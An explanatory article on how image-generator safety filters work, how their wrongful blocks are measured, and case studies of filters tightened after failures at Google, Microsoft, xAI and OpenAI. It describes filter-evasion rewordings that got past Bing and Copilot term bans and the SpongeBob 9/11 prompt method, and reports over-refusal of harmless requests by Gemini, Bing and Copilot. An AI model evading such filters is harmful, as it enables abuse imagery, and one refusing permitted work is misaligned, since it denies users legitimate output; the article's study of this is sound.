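# How Image Generator Safety Filters Overcorrect After Public Failures, and How to Measure and Prevent It

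## How an image generator decides what to block

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt, and often from an uploaded picture as well. Companies that offer one to the public write a policy on what it may produce and enforce it with safety filters, which are automated checks on requests and finished images. Every filter lets some harmful images through and stops some harmless requests. When a harmful image gets through and makes the news, the company often tightens its filters, which then stop more harmless requests too. Critics call this overcorrection. Whether a particular case is overcorrection depends on how the filters work and how their mistakes are counted.

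### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of one wrestler pinning another to the mat. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, tests its image filters in policy areas such as sexual content, violence and gore, hate, and self-harm. An ordinary wrestling match belongs in none of them, so the request is harmless in the sense used here, meaning that the provider's own policy allows it. But it is awkward for a filter because the image would show bare skin, close contact and one person using force on another.

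The chat model handles the request first. OpenAI (2025) called it "a first line of defense" in GPT-4o's built-in image generation. Safety training teaches the model to decline some requests, and when it declines, it never calls the image tool. Earlier conversation can make a refusal less or more likely. Mention of a school tournament makes clear that the request concerns sport, but it also suggests that the wrestlers are minors.

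If the chat model goes ahead, the request must pass a policy check before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says that language models perform this check and that requests that fail are blocked. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, from April 2026, classifiers did this job for the earlier model, so OpenAI changed the kind of filter within months.

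A second check follows inside the image system, where OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, which takes in both text and pictures, to monitor everything that goes into the generator. The 2.5 safeguards analyze the prompt and uploaded image together because each can be harmless without the other. A photograph of a teammate in a singlet is harmless, and so are the words "take the clothes off" when the picture shows a shop dummy, but that photograph and those words together are a request for a fake nude of a real person.

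Once a request passes these checks, the generator makes the picture, and the same monitor checks it before the user sees it. This last check can block a request that passed all the others, because the picture contains things that nobody asked for. The same wrestling prompt may produce two athletes in singlets on one run and two bare torsos with a badly placed hand on the next. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generators, runs similar checks on prompts and images, and either blurs the picture or prevents its generation. It acknowledges that its filter sometimes flags an image when the user didn't ask for or intend anything inappropriate, and it doesn't charge for the blurred result.

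A flag can also have consequences after the request is over. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and sometimes suspends accounts for repeated misuse. Outside ChatGPT, developers who build on OpenAI's services may add their own filters, since OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* (child sexual abuse material) makes them responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

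A block at any stage ends the request, so a violating image has to slip past every check. Harmless requests also have to pass every check, so wrongful blocks can add up. If each of three checks wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless requests, the whole system stops between 1 and 3 percent of them, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, wrongly stopping one harmless request in a thousand would mean about 4 million wrongful blocks a week.

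### The kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. *Trust and Safety Resources and Tools* (2020), from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection software, offers a list of more than 37,000 terms and phrases in several languages to services with messaging, search or generative prompts. A word list checks only spelling, so if "choke" is on it, the filter blocks a request for a choke hold in a judo final along with a request for a strangling, but allows "one man's forearm across the other's throat". Developers can add exceptions and longer phrases, but no list covers every way to word a request.

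For pictures, the nearest equivalent is hash matching. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, explain that it compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of material that people have already identified and verified. It works well for known abuse images but can't catch a newly generated picture, because no list contains its fingerprint. For uploads, OpenAI therefore combines hash matching for known material with a classifier from Thorn for new material, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*.

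A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely an item is to belong to a category. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the vendor's documentation for one such product, describes the usual output. The software turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and uses it to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each class. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. A score can also be used to prioritize items for review, as in Google's Content Safety API, one of the tools in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

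How much context a classifier can use depends on what it receives and on how its makers defined the category. OpenAI, for example, publishes the definitions for its free developer moderation tool in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). "Violence" covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, with no exception for sport. "Sexual" covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", but the pixels don't show what an image was meant to do. A classifier that receives only the wrestling picture has to go by skin, posture and contact. The tool returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category and indicates whether text or image triggered it, but a score of 0.7 does not show whether the hold or the bare shoulders produced it. Some categories, including the one for sexual content involving minors, accept only text.

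Older versions of Stable Diffusion used a cruder method, which compared each finished image with a fixed list of banned concepts. No documentation existed, so the researchers behind *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out the method for version 1.4 from the public code. The filter relied on CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and phrases into embeddings that one can compare. It took the embedding of the finished image, *u*, and computed its cosine similarity with each of 17 stored embeddings, *v*, that stood for sensitive concepts:

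cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The value approaches 1 as the two lists of numbers come closer to pointing in the same direction, and the filter marked an image as unsafe if the value was above the threshold for that concept. There was also a set of "special care" concepts. When an image came close to one of those, the filter lowered the thresholds for the other 17 concepts, so a weaker resemblance to them was enough. The filter did not use the prompt, so a picture of wrestlers that came close to a stored concept for nudity would have been marked unsafe even if the prompt had named the Olympic final. The user could not have looked up why, because the code contained the numbers for the 17 concepts but not the words behind them.

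Reasoning models can use the most context. These language models receive the written policy along with the item and reason about whether the policy applies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a text-only test in which the company supplied several policies at once and counted a model as accurate only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. Small models built for the purpose did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. With an image filter of this kind, a provider can write "contact sports are allowed" into the policy, and the model can apply it without new training. OpenAI's monitor seems to have moved in this direction during 2026. In April the company described it as trained to reason about content policies, and the description for Images 2.5 added the intent of the prompt.

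Even so, a reasoning model can use only the information the system passes to it, so it cannot check whether the person who writes "for a coaching manual" is a coach. And if the policy bans "sexualised" poses without defining the word, the decision about the wrestlers depends on how the model interprets it.

### Changing the request instead of blocking it

A system can also change what the user asked for. In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, a model reasons about the request before the generator starts, and OpenAI trained that model to turn a request that violates its policy into a safe one and fulfill that instead. On test prompts written to provoke violations, 6.7 percent of the images from this mode broke the policy before any filter acted, compared with 22.0 percent in the ordinary mode.

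Rewriting a prompt is gentler than refusing it and may serve the user better when the request is borderline, but it makes mistakes harder to notice. If the system wrongly decides that the wrestling prompt violates the policy, the user may receive two athletes shaking hands in tracksuits. The log records a successful request, and the user may blame a weak image model. Counting blocks misses these cases, so auditors of a system that rewrites prompts have to compare the images with the original requests. Rewriting can also fail by adding things the user didn't ask for.

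### Counting the mistakes

A false positive, or wrongful block, is a harmless request that the filter blocks. A false negative, or miss, is a violating request or image that the filter lets through. The invented figures below show how a classifier handles 1,000 requests at two thresholds. Of these requests, 20 are violating and 980 are harmless, so the base rate (the share of requests that are violating) is 2 percent.

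| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating, blocked | 12 | 18 |
| Violating, let through (false negatives) | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 10 | 49 |
| Harmless, let through | 970 | 931 |
| Recall | 12 of 20 = 60% | 18 of 20 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 980 = 1% | 49 of 980 = 5% |
| Precision | 12 of 22 = 55% | 18 of 67 = 27% |

Recall is the share of violating requests that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were violating. People often confuse the last two, but the difference matters. In the right-hand column, the filter blocks only 5 percent of harmless requests, yet nearly three quarters of the requests it blocks are harmless.

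Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised both recall and the false positive rate. Lowering a threshold can never reduce either one, because the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, plus any requests that score between the two thresholds. Precision usually falls, because the classifier was less sure about those additional requests.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which no threshold controls. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

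precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

At the lower threshold, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05. If only 2 requests in 1,000 were violating instead of 20, precision would drop from 27 percent to about 3.5 percent with no change to the filter. Test sets usually contain far more violating material than live traffic, so precision measured on a test set does not apply to live traffic. OpenAI (2026) reports offline and online evaluation separately in its model card for a new classifier of child abuse images, and includes a separate section on precision in live use. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card because such figures help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers.

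Changing a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a better model can reduce both. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new chat model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. However, training a better model takes time, and a company in the middle of a scandal can change a threshold the same day.

### Tightening and overcorrection

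Tightening is any change that makes a system block more. A company can lower a threshold, which mostly affects borderline requests that used to score just under it. Banning a term affects only requests that contain it, but blocks all of them, even when the context is clearly harmless. The company can also disable a feature, such as editing uploaded photographs of people. This is the surest way to stop a particular abuse, but it also blocks every legitimate request to use that feature, a false positive rate of 100 percent. If the company instead closes a feature only to minors or to people without a verified account, the same request can succeed for one person and fail for another. With a reasoning model, the company can also edit the policy text that the model applies, which is less visible than the other changes.

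A filter overcorrects when tightening it does more harm through added wrongful blocks than it prevents. A high false positive rate alone does not prove overcorrection, because the filter may have been just as strict before the failure. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 caught 6 more violating requests and wrongly blocked 39 more harmless ones, or 6.5 for each extra catch. Whether that was too many depends on what the 6 requests would have produced. Few people would object to the extra blocks if the 6 were sexual images of children, but the old threshold was probably better if they were slightly too gory film posters.

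To call a real tightening of the filter an overcorrection, one must show that it caused the extra blocks and that the blocked requests were harmless under the provider's own policy. A new image model, or a wave of users testing the limits after a news story, can raise the number of refusals with no change to the filter. Companies also sometimes rewrite the policy along with the filter, and a request that the new policy forbids is no longer a false positive. Such a change may deserve criticism as a policy choice, but it is not a filter error. A fair comparison judges requests from before and after the change by the same written rules.

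The harm prevented is harder to establish, because a catch counts only if nothing else would have stopped the image. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in its ordinary mode, the prompt check flagged 77.2 percent of the violating images, but only 8.8 percent were caught by the prompt check and missed by the image check. If a company tightened its prompt filter and counted every violating request it then stopped as harm prevented, it would include many that the image check would have stopped anyway. Likewise, a harmless request that the image check would have blocked anyway doesn't count against the stricter prompt filter. Comparing the remaining totals requires deciding how much preventing harm matters relative to avoiding wrongful blocks, and people who agree on every count may disagree about that.

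## What happened after well-known failures

Public information about the best-known failures comes from news reports and company statements. These usually establish what went wrong, and often that a filter changed afterwards, but they rarely show how many harmless requests the change blocked or how much harm it prevented. In at least one case, the filter was already blocking harmless requests before the scandal began.

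### Google Photos, 2015

The earliest case involves Google Photos, an app that labels pictures rather than making them, but it shows how long a quick fix can last. A couple of months after the app's release in May 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". According to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former Google employees blamed the training images, which included too few photos of Black people, and said that too few staff had tested the feature before its release.

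Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. This prevented a repeat of the insult, but people who had photographed gorillas at the zoo could no longer search for them. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that searches of a collection of 40,000 images returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked, as did searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys that left out the word "monkey". Google seems to have banned particular words, much as a word list does in an image generator, although the software could still tell many primates apart.

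The block later expanded to other primates. When The New York Times tested the app in 2023 with 44 images, searches for baboons and orangutans also failed, and lemurs were the only primates it could find. Apple's photo app had the same gap, although the newspaper described no similar scandal at Apple, which declined to comment. Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a photo, would not name a gorilla but offered pictures of other gorillas as matches, so Google's software could probably recognize them. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, describes the block as still in place nearly a decade after the incident. It mentions no new test, so the 2023 result is the latest firm evidence.

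Google's block on "gorilla" has a better-documented cause than most later cases. A Google spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the company had censored the word after the 2015 incident. In 2023 another spokesman, Michael Marconi, said Google blocked monkeys and apes in general because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Comparing benefit with risk is the right way to judge whether a tighter filter is an overcorrection, but Google gave no figures for either.

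Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, reached the same conclusion as the company. She argued that people seldom need to label a gorilla, while one mistake can spread a harmful stereotype, and that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion error will surface. This is a strong argument for removing the label in 2015, but a weaker one for keeping it off eight years later, and Mitchell said she had supported the removal "at least for a while". Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could now distinguish primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

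### Bing Image Creator, 2023

In early October 2023, soon after Microsoft added OpenAI's new DALL-E 3 model to Bing Image Creator, people used the tool to make pictures of cartoon characters carrying out the September 11 attacks. The technology news site 404 Media described the method in *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*. Bing already filtered violence, terrorism and images of real people, but a prompt that put SpongeBob in the cockpit of a plane "flying toward two tall skyscrapers" didn't mention any of them.

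It is less clear what Microsoft changed. After contacting the company for comment, a reporter found that Bing rejected "twin towers" with a warning, and a colleague got the same warning for "the World Trade Center", according to The Verge's *Bing’s AI image generator tries to block ‘twin towers’ prompts* (2023). Microsoft promised to improve its systems but did not say whether it had recently blocked those terms. Kotaku Australia (2023) listed "Twin Towers" among terms that were banned while the abuse was going on, so the ban may have predated the scandal. OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023) treats the blocked prompts as Microsoft's response, but it is an incident record that draws on news coverage, so it doesn't settle whether the ban came first. The ban was also easy to evade. The Verge still got the towers by asking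 for Mario flying toward "two twin tall towers skyscrapers in New York City".

Within days, users were complaining that Bing blocked requests unrelated to the attacks. PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of 'Microsoft's Censorship'* (2023) reports that Bing blocked "a cat with a cowboy hat and boots" and that one user reported losing access over it. Another user asked for people dancing on a cake and got a ballerina standing next to one. Bing then blocked the user's next prompt, which described that image. It also refused to show a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer.

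Bing's "surprise me" button makes a random image without a prompt from the user. TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI's Image Creator* reported that Bing was blocking about a third of these images, based on tests by the news site Windows Central. This is closer to a measurement than the other complaints are, because the user could not have written a provocative prompt. But some of the images may have broken the rules, and without a similar test from before October, the figure can't show whether the rate of blocking changed.

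Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's Windows and web products, first responded to the complaints with "Hmm. This is weird – checking", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* (2023). On October 11 he wrote that the company had received reports and was "improving the moderation system", according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft* (2023). He did not say in either reply that Microsoft had tightened the filter, or why.

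The clearest loosening came a month later and affected only the word "Disney". In October, fake posters for a Pixar film about Hitler and the Holocaust had spread online, and the Financial Times reported that Disney had raised concerns about its intellectual property. Bing began rejecting prompts that contained "Disney", then accepted them again within days. A 404 Media reporter saw the rule change during a single morning, when Bing rejected "Disney" and a few minutes later accepted "Disney logo" and drew the logo perfectly. There is no comparable record of Bing loosening the filter as a whole. Windows Latest (2024) was still reporting restrictions on phrases such as "short black hair" in December 2024.

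Bing had been blocking harmless requests for months before the scandal over the September 11 images, so those images can't explain all of its overblocking. OnMSFT's *Microsoft’s Bing Image Creator faces content filtering issues with DALL-E 3 integration* (2023) reported that even the word "Bing" triggered a warning when Microsoft launched the tool in March 2023. In late September, a week or so before the scandal, 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that Bing blocked "Julius Caesar petting a cat" and "Marcus Aurelius riding a unicorn", though it accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" alone. Users had also reported blocks on "American flag" and on images of geese. Microsoft replied at the time that it "may block prompts that could be harmful even if not perceived that way".

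The best evidence of a change in October comes from Jez Corden of Windows Central, who made cartoonish zombie apocalypse pictures one week and found the prompts blocked the next. But the pictures were violent and used copyrighted characters, so the blocks may have been correct under Microsoft's rules. Microsoft probably tightened the filter in October, but nobody seems to have tried the cat in boots prompt in September, so we don't know whether the tightening caused that block.

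### Microsoft Designer, 2024

Three months later, in late January 2024, Microsoft faced a much more serious failure when sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post reportedly got more than 47 million views. The images came from the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, another Microsoft image tool, to make sexual images of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. Microsoft's rules already prohibited such images.

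Microsoft then added protections to Designer, including stronger filtering of text prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The sequence of events is well documented, but Microsoft said it could not prove that Designer had made the images, according to Curto News' *Microsoft Fixes flaw that led to the creation of pornographic deepfakes*. The company may still have had good reason to close the loophole, since people were using it for the same kind of abuse.

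None of these reports mentions a harmless request that the new protections blocked. Such requests may have gone unnoticed while attention was on the abuse, but on the available evidence the tightening was justified and not an overcorrection. X responded much more bluntly, blocking searches for Swift's name for two days from January 27, which also affected fans looking for concert news. However, that block applied to a social network's search box, not an image generator.

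Microsoft tightened its image tools again in March 2024, and this time the changes affected harmless requests. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on Copilot Designer, had tested it in his spare time and found that it produced violent and sexual images, including violent scenes related to abortion rights (The Decoder, *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator*, 2024). In December he reported this inside the company and asked it to withdraw the product, but it did not. He wrote to US senators in January. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the story became news.

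Within days Copilot was rejecting "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Its warning for "make an image of a pro choice person" included "Sometimes even safe content can be blocked by mistake", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*. A request for a "pro life person" got the same warning. People with political opinions are ordinary subjects for pictures. Jones had complained about what the generator did with such subjects, and Microsoft responded by blocking the words.

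The new blocks stopped some harmless requests but still let some gruesome images through. The broadcaster CNBC could still make pictures of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces. Copilot refused when a Windows Central writer typed "automobile accident", but complied when the writer typed "can you generate an image of an automobile accident". Microsoft told CNBC that it was "putting additional controls in place", which supports the link to Jones's complaint, but it did not publicly explain why it blocked individual terms. The reports don't mention any later loosening of the blocks.

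### Gemini, 2024

Google's trouble with Gemini began when it tried to avoid other companies' failures. In February 2024 it added image generation to the Gemini chatbot. Within weeks users were sharing pictures of Native Americans in Viking dress and of Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people as Nazi soldiers, according to GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race*. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

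The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, in which Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generation, such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity. But this tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical context. Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some prompts entirely because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

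The second fault is over-refusal, which companies seldom admit so plainly. It does not fit the usual account of filters overcorrecting after a scandal, because Gemini was refusing harmless requests before the scandal, and Google apologised for those refusals too. If Google was overreacting to earlier failures, they were ones it had seen in image generation generally and wanted to avoid. Other companies also make changes without a scandal, as Stability AI did before the 2024 US election. Raghavan confirmed that Gemini had become too cautious "over time" but did not explain why.

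In this case, at least, both the tightening and the loosening are on the public record. The tightening was the halt itself, during which Gemini refused every request for a picture of a person, however innocent. Google could have banned a list of historical prompts instead, but that would have left both faults in place for every other prompt. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. In late August 2024, about six months later, Google announced that images of people would come back in stages, starting with early access for paying subscribers who used Gemini in English. Google still banned photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all depictions of minors.

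GZERO also tried OpenAI's DALL-E, which would draw an American soldier from the First World War or earlier but refused to draw one from the Second World War or any later conflict. When the system was asked why, its answer cited the sensitivity of the Second World War, though a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of the real cause. The result still shows that a generator can refuse ordinary historical subjects without a current scandal of its own.

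### Grok, 2025 to 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is built into X. A user could reply to someone else's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. 404 Media reported on such edits in May 2025. In August, The Verge reported that Grok's image and video tool, Imagine, had made sexually explicit images and videos of Taylor Swift from a prompt that did not ask for them. By late December, requests to undress women in photos had become a trend on X, and in the first days of January 2026 the trend was international news.

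Over ten minutes on January 2, Reuters counted 102 attempts to use Grok to put women in bikinis. An analysis of 24 hours on January 5 and 6, reported by Bloomberg, estimated that Grok was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times the rate of the five largest deepfake websites combined. Another analysis, reported by Fortune, looked at 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. About 2 percent, or roughly 400 images, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

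Wired reported that Grok's own website and app produced more graphic material than X did. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined 800 items it had recovered and found that almost 10 percent showed very young, photorealistic people in sexual activities. The recovered items may not be typical of everything Grok made. But even if the true share was far lower, the harm was much greater than in the Bing case, so even severe tightening could have been justified.

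xAI's early public response did not suggest urgency. It answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", and Musk posted laughing emojis at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. The first restriction came on January 9, when Grok's account on X stopped posting generated images for anyone but paying subscribers. It did not remove the ability to undress people. Everyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X, as well as Grok's website and app. The paywall also stopped harmless requests from people who didn't pay, a drawback that critics were quick to point out alongside others.

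On January 14 xAI went further and announced that X users could no longer use Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. This rule was better because it targeted the abuse and left other edits alone. But later that month CBS News found that verified X users could still make such images, as could people using the website and app. A rule that sounds complete when announced may cover only some of the routes to the generator, leaving the others unfiltered.

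Without waiting for xAI, Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia suspended access on January 11, and the Philippines followed on January 16. The blocks stopped all use of the chatbot in those countries, harmless as well as abusive. The Philippines lifted its ban on January 21, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia followed on January 23, after X added safety measures, and Indonesia restored access on February 1. The governments lifted the blocks because they had made access depend on changes at the company. We can infer little from this about Grok's own filters, which the company had made stricter to win that access back.

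xAI added further restrictions in March. It removed the setting that let users choose to see adult content, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). By March 19 it had limited Imagine to paying subscribers on the website and in the app, which closed free routes that the January paywall had left open. PiunikaWeb reported that soon afterwards, paying users found some of their adult videos had vanished. Others saw messages accusing them of making child abuse material and were mistakenly locked out of their accounts. If those reports are right, the wrongful blocks had become much more harmful to the people affected, who lost whole accounts rather than single pictures.

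Then, on April 30, Grok began rejecting edits with the message "Content Moderated". Users could still make new images, but the system blocked nearly every attempt to change an image Grok had already generated. According to the complaints, this happened even when the figures were fully clothed and the edit was minor. One user was only trying to keep a character's appearance consistent from scene to scene. Another could add clothes to a figure but not remove them. Some of these users had paid $30 for three months of Premium mainly to use the image tools.

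Many users assumed that xAI had quietly tightened its filters again, which was plausible given the earlier restrictions. Others thought the blocks were a bug connected with a new agent feature, and one shared a screenshot of what looked like a message from support staff saying that a fix was on the way. PiunikaWeb doubted the screenshot because X offers no live chat support. By May 1, users were reporting that edits, including adult ones, worked again in the Imagine tab, while edits through chat or the agent feature still triggered the filter.

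A bug would explain the quick and uneven recovery at least as well as a change of policy. xAI may also have tightened the filter and then partly reversed the change after the complaints. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a statement from the company or a record of its changes. Many of the blocks were wrongful whatever the cause. Musk had said that Grok refuses only illegal requests and adapts to local law, and a small change to a clothed, invented character is neither illegal nor an edit of a real person.

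Meanwhile the original abuse continued. On June 11 Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The same day Canada's Privacy Commissioner announced a finding that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Other authorities had opened investigations, among them Britain's communications regulator and data protection office, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the European Union and California's attorney general. French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk did not attend a hearing there in April. Irish police had 244 investigations open by early March, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material. Some governments also turned to new laws. Several people sued, including Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, and three teenagers in Tennessee who said a Grok user had turned pictures of them into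 child abuse images.

Of all the cases, Grok's has the best-documented failure and the most visible series of restrictions. The January restrictions are strongly linked to the scandal, because they were announced within days of the outcry and addressed the same kind of edit. The link between the scandal and the edits blocked in April is much weaker. Grok's restrictions were too loose in some places for months and apparently too strict in others by April, so the case is a poor example of simple overcorrection.

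### Sora 2, 2025

OpenAI's Sora 2 makes videos rather than still images, but its first weeks followed a similar course. OpenAI released it with a social app on September 30, 2025, and users soon filled the app with copyrighted cartoon characters. On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control over the use of their characters. Within days, 404 Media reported that Sora was also refusing characters in the public domain, such as Steamboat Willie, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse. On October 16, after users had made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused videos of him at his estate's request.

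Altman's post makes it fairly clear that OpenAI tightened its restrictions and why. But much of the resulting frustration was over requests that OpenAI had decided to stop allowing, such as those for SpongeBob, so these refusals were not false positives. A refusal to draw Steamboat Willie looks more like a false positive, although modern versions of Mickey Mouse are still under copyright and a filter may not reliably distinguish them from Steamboat Willie. No firm public record shows how many such requests Sora refused or whether OpenAI later corrected the filter.

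### Which cases complete the cycle

None of these cases has good evidence for all four steps of the usual overcorrection story in order: a public failure, a tightened filter, complaints that harmless requests no longer work, and a loosened filter. Grok comes closest, but only if the April blocks were a deliberate tightening. Loosening is the step most often missing, and where it did happen, it is unclear whether complaints about harmless requests were the reason.

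| Case | Failure | Tightening | Complaints about harmless blocks | Loosening | Complete cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | Yes | Yes, confirmed by Google | Yes | None found as of 2023 | No |
| Bing, October 2023 | Yes | Probable, not confirmed | Yes, but some predate the failure | Improvements promised | No |
| Bing's "Disney" ban, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes, within days | No |
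| Microsoft Designer, January 2024 | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported | No |
| Microsoft Copilot, March 2024 | Yes | Yes, new controls confirmed | Yes | None reported | No |
| Gemini, 2024 | Yes | Yes, images of people halted | Yes, but before the halt | Yes, in stages from August | No, the order differs |
| Grok, January to March 2026 | Yes | Yes, in several steps | Yes, including mistaken account locks | National blocks lifted, but not the company's own limits | No |
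| Grok's blocked edits, April 2026 | Yes, in January | Uncertain, possibly a bug | Yes | Partial, within a day | Only if the block was deliberate |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | Yes | Yes, announced by OpenAI | Yes | Not established | No |

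## Why sports, medical and art images are blocked

Ordinary sports, medical and art images share visible features with banned ones, so blocks on them are easier to predict than seemingly random blocks, such as Bing's refusal to draw a cat in a cowboy hat.

| Cue | Banned image | Sport | Medicine | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare skin | Pornography | Swimmer | Breast examination | Reclining nude |
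| Bodies in contact | Sexual activity, assault | Judo throw | Chest compressions | Rodin's *The Kiss* |
| Blood and wounds | Gore, self-harm | Boxer with a cut eyebrow | Surgical incision | Crucifixion |
| Weapons | Murder, terrorism | Biathlete with a rifle | Scalpel | Judith beheading Holofernes |
| Children | Child abuse images | Junior gymnast | Toddler with a rash | Cherub |

A classifier that relies on these cues will often give harmless pictures a fairly high score. Such pictures fall just under the blocking threshold, so lowering it even slightly blocks them, while a landscape or a plate of food would still pass.

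Written category definitions only partly prevent these blocks. OpenAI's free moderation tool excludes sex education and wellness from its "sexual" category, so an image of a breast examination should pass if the classifier can identify the image's purpose. The "violence" category has no similar exception that would cover a boxer's cut eyebrow. The tool also checks images for self-harm, including cutting, which a surgical wound on a forearm can resemble.

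Safety also depends much more on filters for some cues than for others. When OpenAI tested the main Images 2.5 model on prompts designed to produce violating images, its filters blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts but only 16.3 percent of those for violence and gore. Most of the violent prompts produced an acceptable picture without being blocked. OpenAI can't rely on the generator to tone down nudity in the same way, so it has less room to relax that filter.

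### Sport

Suppose someone asks for a boxer celebrating a win with a cut above one eye. The prompt describes a victory and will probably pass the prompt check. The blood appears only in the finished picture, so the output check is the one most likely to block it.

The evidence for sport is only anecdotal. A digital artist reported that Midjourney, another image generator, produced an athlete in a tracksuit when asked for a female Olympian in mid-throw, and that a later version fixed this. A filter may have rewritten the request, or the model may have learned to draw athletes that way.

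Carolina Are, a content moderation researcher who also teaches pole dancing, found in 2019 that Instagram was omitting her pictures from its #FemaleFitness results. According to The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), she described the affected posts as "women working out in a very tame way", while pictures of oiled men under #MaleFitness were unaffected. The newspaper also ran photos of people exercising through commercial image classifiers but published no separate figures for them. Sports images share enough cues with banned images that wrongful blocks are likely, but this evidence doesn't show how common they are.

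### Medicine

A parent might upload a photo of a toddler's rash and ask for a labelled drawing to show a doctor. The input check would block the request before the generator drew anything, because the photo shows a child's bare skin.

A father in San Francisco had a similar experience with Google, though no image generator was involved. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) reports that in February 2021 the father, Mark, noticed that his son's penis was swollen and photographed it with his Android phone. A nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's system for detecting child abuse images flagged the photos. They were new, so the flag must have come from a classifier rather than hash matching.

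Human review did not correct the mistake. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Google employees looked through Mark's whole collection of family photos as well as the flagged one. Police in San Francisco cleared him, as police in Houston cleared another father in the same position. Google refused to restore Mark's account even after he sent it the police finding of "no crime committed" and the Times contacted the company. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that one wrongful flag can make someone lose far more than one picture, and that adding a human reviewer does not guarantee a correction.

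The best-documented medical case concerns adults. In 2020, Instagram's nudity classifier detected and removed a post of eight photographs showing breast cancer symptoms, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples, according to CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law. The removal violated Instagram's own rules, which made an exception for breast cancer awareness. Instagram's owner, Meta, accepts in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that it removed the post in error.

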